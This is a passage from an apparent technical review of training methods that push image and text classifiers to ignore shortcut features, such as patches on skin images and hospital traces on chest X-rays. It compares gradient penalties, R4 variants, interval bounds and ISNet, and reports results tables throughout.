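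Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so they tried three substitutes. The simplest averages the loss over random noise in the masked region. Another uses projected gradient descent to search for the most harmful change, taking repeated small steps that raise the loss while staying within the limit. They found that seven steps were enough.

The remaining method is interval bound propagation. It gives each masked pixel a range of possible values, then computes the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the class scores. Training uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each of the others. If the network still classifies the image correctly with those scores, no permitted change to the patch can make it wrong.

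Their theoretical argument starts from their result that, for Gaussian processes, zero slopes at the training points are not enough unless the whole function is very smooth. Let $r$ be the prior mean of the inverse squared length scale, which is large for functions that vary quickly. With the gradient penalty, a change of size $\delta$ in the irrelevant feature can alter the output by an amount that grows with $r\delta$. For perturbation training, they prove instead that the output changes by at most

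$$2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from a training point along the irrelevant feature and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ measures how well training covered the possible values of the irrelevant feature. It is the largest distance, along that feature, from any input to one on which the network already has a low loss. If training covers everything, $C$ is zero and the output doesn't depend on the irrelevant feature, however quickly the function varies elsewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will achieve a small $C$.

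A further result explains why it may not. Take $D$ irrelevant features that each equal the label, and one core feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. A linear model trained with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the core feature a weight of

$$\frac{K}{K+D}$$

With $K = 10$, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 for a hundred. Independent noise averages out over many features, so the model can still recover the shortcut by combining them. This is a realistic concern because a patch covers many pixels of much the same colour. Heo and colleagues therefore also combined perturbation training with the gradient penalty.

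### What changed on the skin images

A small convolutional network was trained on ISIC, and its accuracy was measured separately for three groups. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy for the two groups without patches.

| Training | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Malignant (%) | Mean without patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
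| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Every correction improved the network's accuracy on benign lesions without a patch but also made it miss more cancers. With the gradient penalty, the share of malignant lesions it missed rose from 20% to 37%. Mean accuracy over the two groups barely changed, and accuracy on each group varied by several points between runs.

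We would expect this pattern if the network stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer. But a doctor could get much the same result from the plain network by raising the score threshold for answering "malignant". That would raise worst-group accuracy without teaching the network anything new about skin. The AUC figures that Rieger and colleagues report do not depend on this threshold, and they rose only from 0.87 to 0.89 on images without patches.

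Heo and colleagues also tested the networks more directly by painting over the patch in benign images with its average value and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with worst-case search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds. With the gradient penalty added to the interval bounds, accuracy on the painted images was 82.5%. The painted area may itself have caused errors, and the results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, but drops of this size suggest that the corrected networks still used the patch to some extent.

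### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues went back to penalising gradients but looked beyond the training image. Their method, robustly right for the right reasons or R4, has the objective

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon} \big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

The maximum is over all changes $\xi$ to the masked features up to size $\varepsilon$. In the logistic example, the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters a great deal:

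| Distance searched from $x = 1$ | Largest gradient | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.69 |

R4 penalises the quantity in the middle column, and Heo and colleagues penalise the one in the right-hand column. Both stay small until the search has almost completely removed the patch.

If the masked gradient is at most $\delta^*$ throughout the neighbourhood, then by the mean value theorem, moving the masked features by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta^*\varepsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon/2)$, and their proof assumes that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative. That is not true in general, but their bound holds without it. Unlike strong weight decay, the objective also leaves the gradients on core features unconstrained.

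Finding the largest gradient exactly is intractable, so there are again three approximations:

- The sampled variant, Rand-R4, draws $k$ random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst.
- The adversarial variant, Adv-R4, takes $k$ steps towards the point where the gradient differs most from the gradient at the image.
- The certified variant, Cert-R4, runs interval bounds forwards through the network and then backwards through the gradient calculation, which gives a range for every possible gradient in the neighbourhood.

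Sampling and searching can miss the worst point and so underestimate the maximum, while the interval bounds always overestimate it. Ghitu and colleagues count $k$ forward and backward passes per image for sampling, $2k$ for searching and 2 for the interval bounds, so this certified variant needs the least compute.

The objective contains the *size* of the masked gradient, but the formulas that approximate it for image networks measure how much the gradient *changes* between the image and a nearby point. For a linear model $f(x) = 3x$, the gradient is 3 everywhere and never changes, so a penalty on the change alone would let the model depend entirely on $x$. The accuracy figures suggest that this problem did not arise in the trained networks, but the theory covers the objective and not these formulas.

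### The 2025 comparison

Ghitu and colleagues compared the variants with the earlier methods on six datasets. The table gives average accuracy over groups, then worst-group accuracy, each with its standard deviation across runs. The smoothed gradient is the average of the gradients at noisy copies of the image.

| Training | ISIC, average (%) | ISIC, worst group (%) | Plant, average (%) | Plant, worst group (%) |
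|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 70.8 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 74.5 ± 6.2 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Smoothed-gradient penalty | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 69.8 ± 9.9 | 61.9 ± 24.5 |
| Interval bounds (Heo) | 82.8 ± 1.7 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 75.8 ± 6.4 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty (Heo) | 83.3 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.5 ± 1.6 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
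| Rand-R4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 67.2 ± 8.2 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.6 ± 2.4 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.7 ± 2.3 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

In the plant images, the network has to classify leaf tissue as healthy or infected with a leaf-spot disease. The shortcut is the nutrient solution in the background. In Heo and colleagues' version of the test, the test images have a uniform background, so any method that makes the network ignore the background should do well.

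On Decoy MNIST, the certified variant reached 97.0% average accuracy and 94.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 93.1% and 88.1% for Heo's combined method. The sampled and adversarial variants were only slightly better than the combined method. Ghitu and colleagues also made Decoy DERM, a set of skin images with a coloured patch added in one corner. On this set, worst-group accuracy was 68.3% with the gradient penalty, 70.1% with the combined method and 78.1% with the certified variant.

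The two other datasets needed larger pretrained networks. Salient ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs with masks for core and irrelevant regions. The test adds noise to each region in turn and compares the accuracies to compute a score called relative core sensitivity. A score of zero means noise reduces accuracy equally in both regions, and 100, the best score, means the network depends only on the core region.

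Decoy IMDB is a set of film reviews with a word planted in each. Every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two at random. For text, the penalty applies to gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the words, and the variants search for bad cases by swapping one shortcut word for another.

| Training | Salient ImageNet, accuracy (%) | Relative core sensitivity | Decoy IMDB, average (%) | Decoy IMDB, worst group (%) |
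|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.1 | 48.5 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 95.5 | 51.6 | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Smoothed-gradient penalty | 96.4 | 53.4 | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 98.2 | 62.4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 99.1 | 68.5 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

Ghitu and colleagues sum up their results as 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, but no single variant was best on every dataset. The sampled variant was best on ISIC, the certified one on plants and on both sets of images with planted patches, and the adversarial one on Salient ImageNet and the film reviews. A developer has to choose a variant before seeing the test results, and the wrong one can perform worse than an earlier method. The adversarial variant had lower worst-group accuracy than Heo's combined method on ISIC, as did the sampled variant on plants.

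The wide spreads also make many of the rankings uncertain. On ISIC, the certified variant's lead of 0.6 points over the combined method is too small to be meaningful, because the certified variant's results vary by 9.2 points. The sampled variant's lead of 7.2 points is more convincing, with spreads of 4.5 and 2.1. On plants, the sampled variant's worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 29 points, so a single training run could land far from the average. The Salient ImageNet figures are reported without spreads.

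### Why average accuracy fell

On ISIC, the original gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10. This loss was avoidable, since all the other corrections in the comparison raised both figures. Some loss might still be acceptable when a model stops using the patch, because the patch helps on a third of the groups.

The likely cause is that the penalty made the network less sensitive to everything, as it apparently did on the harder version of Decoy MNIST. Ghitu and colleagues computed bounds on how far the gradients could vary in each region. With the penalty, these bounds were more than 200 times smaller than in the plain network, both for the patch and for the rest of the image. Heo and colleagues explain that shrinking all the gradients also shrinks those on the patch, so training can satisfy the penalty without teaching the network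 to tell the patch from the lesion.

Weight decay adds to the smoothing, and it may explain more of the older methods' success than their inventors thought. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy hardly changed when Ghitu and colleagues gave these methods fewer masks but kept the weight decay the same, and it dropped quickly when they changed the weight decay. They suspect that weight decay produces most of the benefit in many of these methods, or is at least indispensable to them. The certified variant needed no weight decay on Decoy MNIST and failed only when it had no masks.

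### Missing and corrupted masks

Few real datasets have a mask for every image. In ISIC, only the benign images with a patch have one, and these make up less than half of the dataset. To test the effect of missing masks, Ghitu and colleagues removed a growing share of them from Decoy MNIST. The gradient penalty and Heo's interval bounds lost worst-group accuracy quickly, while the sampled and adversarial variants kept much more of it. The certified variant's accuracy stayed level until no masks remained. They conclude that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough.

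Some of the accuracy the older methods lost in this test may come from weaker weight decay rather than fewer masks. As the share of masks fell, the researchers lowered the weight decay in the same proportion, to separate its effect from that of the masks. In a different test, they removed images and masks together, and the certified variant lost less than 10 points on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM.

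They also corrupted the masks in four ways. Making them too small did little harm to R4, probably because the uncovered part of the patch looks much like the covered part. Making them too large did the most harm, since an oversized mask also trains the network to ignore part of the core feature. Shifting a mask slightly or moving it elsewhere also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. They recommend making a few accurate masks rather than many rough ones. For an automatic rule like the one for the ISIC patches, it would be safer to miss the edge of a patch than to include part of the lesion.

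### Methods that do not scale

Ghitu and colleagues left the interval-bound methods (Cert-R4 and both of Heo's) out of the tables for Salient ImageNet and Decoy IMDB because the bounds scale poorly to ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and BERT, a language model from 2018.

A network with two neurons shows why. Both neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. But if $x$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range of 0 to 1 and the output a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't account for the neurons' values always being equal. These errors grow from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to be useful. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

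Even on small networks, the certified variant's accuracy fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers without retuning the settings. The sampled and adversarial variants were steadier and also work on larger networks, but they offer no guarantee because they may miss the worst change to the patch.

### Better maps without better behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) raise doubts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* about how well gradient penalties carry over to deeper networks. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner (modelled on the markers in skin images), a background linked to the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They tested a ResNet-18 without pretraining and a pretrained image transformer.

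For the ResNet-18, penalising gradients outside the object, or rewarding attribution maps that matched the object, raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on extra copies of the images that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the maps less. Like the counterexamples on digits, these copies can be made without attribution. They helped most with corner squares and strongly misleading backgrounds. Cutting out the background cannot remove a colour cast, because the cast also covers the object.

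These gains are far smaller than those on Decoy MNIST, partly because the averages include weak shortcuts that left little to correct. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by the model's accuracy on test images with random shortcuts, which should favour the penalties. But they penalised only the gradient at the training image itself, so their results do not show how R4 or perturbation training would perform.

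In one case the researchers combined all their training terms on the images with the most strongly misleading corner square. Accuracy improved, and the network did better on the object alone and worse on the square alone. The maps also moved from the square to the object, but further than the network's behaviour did. They became less faithful, in that altering the regions they ranked highest changed the predictions less than before.

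## Chest X-rays from different hospitals and views

A chest X-ray can show signs of which hospital it came from, because hospitals differ in how they position patients, how they process images, and the style of the letter radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The beam can pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back. Patients who are too ill to stand often get the front-to-back view, so the view can be a sign of disease. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares four public datasets using only back-to-front images, because the view is a well-documented source of distribution shift.

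Any of these traces can become a shortcut. A mask can easily cover a letter, but the view affects the whole image, including the lungs. X-rays therefore allow a harder test of the problem Dembinsky and colleagues found with pictures of clothing, where training improved the attribution maps more than the network's behaviour.

### Classifiers that recognised the source of the image

In 2020, researchers published many neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such models learn. Its dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one US hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label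 perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC (0.5 is chance) of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on the first dataset. Simpler networks did no better. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had little effect compared with collecting better data.

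To see what the networks used, the researchers computed attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the side markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.

They then tested these suspicions by editing images. In one example, they replaced the side marker on a COVID-negative X-ray with the marker from a COVID-positive one. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to an even chance. Only about four in 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The opposite swap lowered the log odds for the COVID-positive image from 10.00 to 4.37, which still left a probability of almost 99%. Moving a patient's shoulders into the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-positive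 images, also raised the predicted odds.

The maps were useful here for choosing which edits to try. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require this kind of analysis before using a model. They also warned that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise the view and the patient's sex at new hospitals too, so part of the remaining 0.76 may have come from features other than disease. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably rare or non-existent, although at least one had reached several hospitals.

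### Reversing the link between hospital and disease

If a network fails at a new hospital because it relies on the wrong part of the X-ray, training it to rely on the right part should help. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* by measuring both the saliency maps and the accuracy of networks trained with several methods meant to correct the problem.

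For their first experiment, they mixed X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with X-rays from the American hospital that supplied DeGrave's negative images. The task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 10% from the American hospital. The validation and test sets reversed these percentages. Every set was split equally between the two hospitals and between the two labels, so the hospital was informative only through its link with the disease.

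This design makes the shortcut actively harmful. Suppose a network scores every PadChest image as sick and every American image as healthy. In the test set, PadChest supplies 10% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones. A random sick patient then gets a higher score than a random healthy one with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The scores tie with probability 0.18, and ties count half, so the AUC is

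$$0.01 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.18 = 0.10$$

The second experiment linked pneumonia to the view in the same way, with 2,696 training images. For comparison, the researchers built versions of both datasets without the link.

For each method, they trained an 18-layer network from ten random starting points. They chose the settings by AUC on validation images in which the link was already reversed. The results therefore depend on the developer having some data where the shortcut misleads, as in several earlier comparisons.

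### GradMask, activation matching and shuffled backgrounds

GradMask is a gradient penalty for problems with two classes. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the network's raw scores for "healthy" and "sick", and let the mask $m$ be 1 on the irrelevant region. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\Big\| m \odot \frac{\partial |s_1 - s_0|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2$$

GradMask's loss targets changes that separate the classes and ignores changes that raise both scores equally. Unlike the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons*, it doesn't shrink to zero as the predicted probability approaches 0.5. GradMask can therefore act on images the network is undecided about, including most images at the start of training.

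*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to reduce overfitting on small medical datasets. With 64 to 128 training images, it raised AUC from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans and by about 0.01 on pancreas and heart scans, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. Most of these changes were no larger than the variation between runs.

Activation matching, which Viviano and colleagues call ActDiff, doesn't use an attribution map during training. It makes a second copy $\tilde x$ of each image, in which the pixels of the irrelevant region are in random order, and adds the penalty

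$$\lambda\,\| h(\tilde x) - h(x)\|_2$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations of a layer near the output. The penalty is zero if the network represents the image the same way whether or not its background is shuffled. Shuffling destroys the background's shapes but keeps its overall brightness, and using a new shuffle each time prevents the network from learning a fixed pattern. A related method trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.

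The control, which is even simpler, trains the classifier only on images with shuffled backgrounds, then tests it on ordinary X-rays. None of the training images has an intact background, so the classifier can't learn a shortcut from one.

For the enlarged hearts, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two hospitals differed visibly. For pneumonia, it was a set of boxes around the affected areas. To score a map, the researchers selected as many of its highest-ranked pixels as the relevant region contained, then divided the area shared by the selection and the region by the total area the two covered. If this overlap is $u$, the share of selected pixels inside the region is $2u/(1+u)$, so an overlap of 0.10 means that about 18% of the selected pixels are inside. Even a random map scores higher when the region is larger, so the overlaps in the two experiments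 are not comparable.

### Better maps without better generalisation

The tables give average AUC with its standard deviation across runs, and overlap for input-gradient maps. The last column is the AUC when the training data had no link. The first table shows the hospital experiment:

| Training | AUC, link reversed | Overlap | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
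| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Second network | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

Shuffling the backgrounds gave the highest AUC, but its attribution maps were no better than the plain network's. GradMask and activation matching greatly improved the maps but raised AUC by only three or four points. None of the methods came close to the 0.93 AUC that plain training reached without the link.

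The view experiment separated maps from performance more clearly:

| Training | AUC, link reversed | Overlap | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Activation matching | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Second network | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

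The plain network's AUC of 0.20 suggests that it relied mainly on the view. Activation matching recovered most of the loss, but its maps overlapped the pneumonia boxes less than before, falling from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients. GradMask had the best input-gradient maps but performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.49. It may still have learned something about pneumonia that was cancelled out by some remaining use of the view.

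Without a link, the corrections barely helped and often did harm. Activation matching lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. Oddly, it performed better with a shortcut in the training data than without one, which suggests that tuning affected these results. GradMask was much safer. Even without a link, it improved the heart maps from 0.48 to 0.55, though AUC rose by only a point.

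The researchers had also run the comparison on artificial images in which the network had to count crosses and a box in a corner gave away the answer. On those images, better saliency maps went with higher AUC. They found no such relationship across the individual X-ray networks and concluded that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose overfitting.

That conclusion is stronger for corrected networks than for plain ones. In both X-ray experiments, the plain network's maps were worse with the link than without it, with overlap falling from 0.48 to 0.40 for hearts and from 0.17 to 0.10 for pneumonia. A poor map can therefore accompany a shortcut, as it did in DeGrave's study. But an improved map after a correction is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone. The corrections affect the maps in different ways, and some change them directly because the maps are part of the loss.

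### When the shortcut lies inside the mask

One explanation is that the masks didn't isolate the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues say that their methods cannot remove a confounder inside the relevant region, and their average images show that the view changed the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. GradMask could have made the network rely more on pixels inside the pneumonia boxes while still letting it use those pixels to detect the view.

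Other evidence makes this plausible. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether a particular image property can separate the two labels. These networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness and contrast affect every part of an image, so covering everything but the lungs wouldn't remove them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which networks could predict a patient's race from medical images. Experts could see no sign of race in those images, so nobody could draw a mask around the signal.

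A shortcut can also be a location within the lungs. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a DenseNet trained to find collapsed lungs concentrated on the upper right lung field, and it generalized less reliably to another hospital than a ResNet whose attention was more widely spread. The paper's explanation is that the location reflected how collapsed lungs arose among the training hospital's patients. A comparison of only two architectures is only suggestive, but using a lung mask to check the DenseNet's maps would not have revealed the problem.

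Attribution outside the lungs can also appear when the network has not learned a shortcut there. A network trained on shuffled backgrounds cannot have learned a shortcut from them, yet its attribution maps still highlighted areas outside the mask. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar patterns elsewhere.

The pattern was broadly similar with integrated gradients and occlusion, so the noisiness of input gradients in deep networks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if the maps were unfaithful, a doctor who used them to judge a network would face the same problem. The small datasets and extreme reversals are better reasons for caution, and Viviano and colleagues say that others should test larger datasets and milder shifts before ruling out a relationship. The circular mask is also very crude, so a network could score well on it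 without concentrating on the heart.

### ISNet: removing relevance from the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) got better results in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of input gradients. Their method, ISNet, trains an ordinary classifier and penalises any relevance that LRP assigns to the background, which for chest X-rays is everything outside the lungs. A separate network generated the lung masks for training, and the trained classifier doesn't need masks or LRP maps.

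For each training image, ISNet computes one LRP map for every class and penalises both positive and negative relevance in all the maps. A map for the predicted class alone could miss a shortcut. For example, if a letter in the corner appears only on COVID-19 images, the network could use it to lower the scores for "healthy" and "pneumonia". "COVID-19" would then have the highest score, even though the letter had no relevance in the COVID-19 map.

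It then takes absolute values and divides each map by its average relevance inside the lungs. The background values go through a weighted average that gives more weight to the highest ones, because a small letter would hardly affect an ordinary average over thousands of pixels. With the usual settings, if the result is $r$, the background penalty simplifies to

$$-\ln\Big(1-\frac{r}{r+1}\Big) = \ln(1+r)$$

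For example, if the weighted background relevance is 2 and the average lung relevance is 4, $r$ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.41. Halving both values leaves the penalty unchanged, while cutting only the background value to 0.4 lowers the penalty to 0.10. Using a ratio therefore addresses a weakness that Heo and colleagues described in gradient penalties, which a network can satisfy by becoming less sensitive to everything. A further term keeps the total relevance in the lungs within a fixed range, so that the maps don't vanish or grow without limit.

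Bassi and colleagues first added shapes to the backgrounds of COVID-19 X-rays, with a different shape for each diagnosis. A plain network's average F1 over the three classes was 0.775 when the test images had the same shapes, 0.434 when they had none and 0.195 when the shapes matched the wrong diagnosis. ISNet's average F1 was 0.775 in all three tests.

They then trained networks on real mixtures of sources and tested them on images from other places. In the COVID-19 data, images with different diagnoses came largely from different sources. In the tuberculosis data, all the sick patients came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another.

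| Training | COVID-19, AUC | COVID-19, F1 | Tuberculosis, AUC | Tuberculosis, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.808 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.566 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.728 | 0.663 |
| Grad-CAM training | 0.724 | 0.466 | 0.676 | 0.599 |
| Cut out the lungs, then classify | 0.833 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 0.576 |
| ISNet | 0.952 | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.738 |

ISNet's lead is large, and the confidence interval for its tuberculosis AUC did not overlap with any other method's. On new tuberculosis images from the training sources, its F1 was 0.974, slightly below the plain network's, which was more than 0.985. We would expect this if ISNet relied less than the plain network on the source of the image. Bassi and colleagues also found that ISNet's maps corresponded to areas a radiologist had marked as diseased.

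These results show that controlling attribution can improve performance at new hospitals, but good attribution maps don't reliably predict that performance. The network that received only cut-out lungs couldn't use the rest of the image, and the planted shapes never affected it. But it did worse on tuberculosis than the network with the older gradient penalty, which the shapes did affect. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the network given cut-out lungs may have learned from their outline. ISNet kept relevance inside the lungs, but its F1 still fell from 0.974 to 0.738 at the new locations.

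Several differences from Viviano's experiments could explain the better outcome. Bassi and colleagues used masks of the lungs rather than a circle or boxes around pneumonia, and they penalised background relevance in proportion to relevance in the lungs. Their test data came from new places, where a shortcut might be missing, whereas Viviano's test set was designed to make the shortcut misleading. Their intervals reflect uncertainty from the test images but not variation between training runs, which mattered a great deal in Viviano's study. ISNet puts no limit on shortcuts inside the lungs, so its success suggests that much of the problem in these datasets lay outside the lungs.

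Bassi and colleagues also showed that removing the background only in training can fail badly. When they gave whole X-rays to a network trained on cut-out lungs, its F1 on the COVID-19 test fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano's shuffled backgrounds caused less trouble in the hospital experiment, perhaps because they kept the original range of brightness. ISNet avoids the mismatch between training and test images by training on whole images. Its main drawback is training time, which can grow with the number of classes because each class needs its own map.

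### Tests in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 tested what better or more plausible maps indicate, though neither used ISNet. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. An extra loss, which didn't use tumour masks, encouraged the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image to match the original image's map after the same flip or crop.

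The most highlighted pixel lay inside the tumour in 36.0% of the images, up from 27.2%, and the share of relevance in the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Three measures of whether the maps described the network more faithfully gave different results. The new network scored better when the highlighted pixels were restored first, the old one scored better when they were deleted first, and the two scored the same when whole regions were removed.

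For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, although the highlighted pixel was in the tumour in less than 13% of cases. The maps may be at fault, but earlier research had shown that the rest of the scan can reveal the tumour type in this dataset. Akter and colleagues used one dataset and one random seed, and did not test the networks on scans from another source, so their study is evidence about faithfulness rather than generalisation.

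Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, asked whether a plausible map at least indicates that an individual prediction is right. They trained a convolutional network and an image transformer on X-rays from the American hospital in Viviano's experiment. They then tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. For each decision, they calculated

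$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

so that a map with attribution spread evenly over the image scores 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so a way to flag them would have been valuable. The table shows how well two scores separated the convolutional network's correct findings from its false alarms, measured by AUC. Confidence is the distance of the network's score from its decision threshold.

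| Hospital | Map score $E$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

After taking confidence into account, findings with attribution more concentrated in the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, but more likely to be right in Hanoi. As a result, an error detector fitted at the training hospital performed worse in Hanoi when it used both the map score and confidence than when it used confidence alone. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings in Hanoi cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores cut it only to 50.3%.

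Much of the reversal probably came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital, because the map score was close to useless within a single disease at both hospitals. LIME and another attribution method, SHAP, showed a similar change between hospitals. For the transformer, the map score was close to chance everywhere.

The mathematics of the convolutional network helps explain why its maps added so little. Its last step averages a grid of features and applies a linear layer. If $M(u,v)$ is the class's map before Grad-CAM removes negative values, $H$ and $W$ are the grid's dimensions, $z$ is the class score and $b$ is a constant, then

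$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z-b)$$

The map therefore spreads the evidence behind the score over the image, and is not an independent check on the score. It can show where the evidence lies, but a confident false alarm usually rests on evidence inside the chest, as a correct finding does. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reported findings had a map score below 1. Measuring how much attribution falls inside the chest also cannot detect a shortcut in the lungs.

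Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mamun and colleagues with similar findings. In that study, attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at a new hospital, while the predicted probabilities became less reliable. In Chapagai and colleagues' own tests, some of the worst failures came from decision thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but the share of these cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The researchers recommend resetting the thresholds with labelled X-rays from a new hospital before using the network there.

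## Image transformers trained to look at the object

The skin and chest studies had only a few labels, and people could name the shortcuts. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, and the misleading clues vary from one kind to the next. One image transformer classified a lemon as a golf ball, apparently because of the grass behind it. Another classified a school bus as a snowplough because of the snow. Nobody could list every such clue, but a person can easily mark the object in most photographs.

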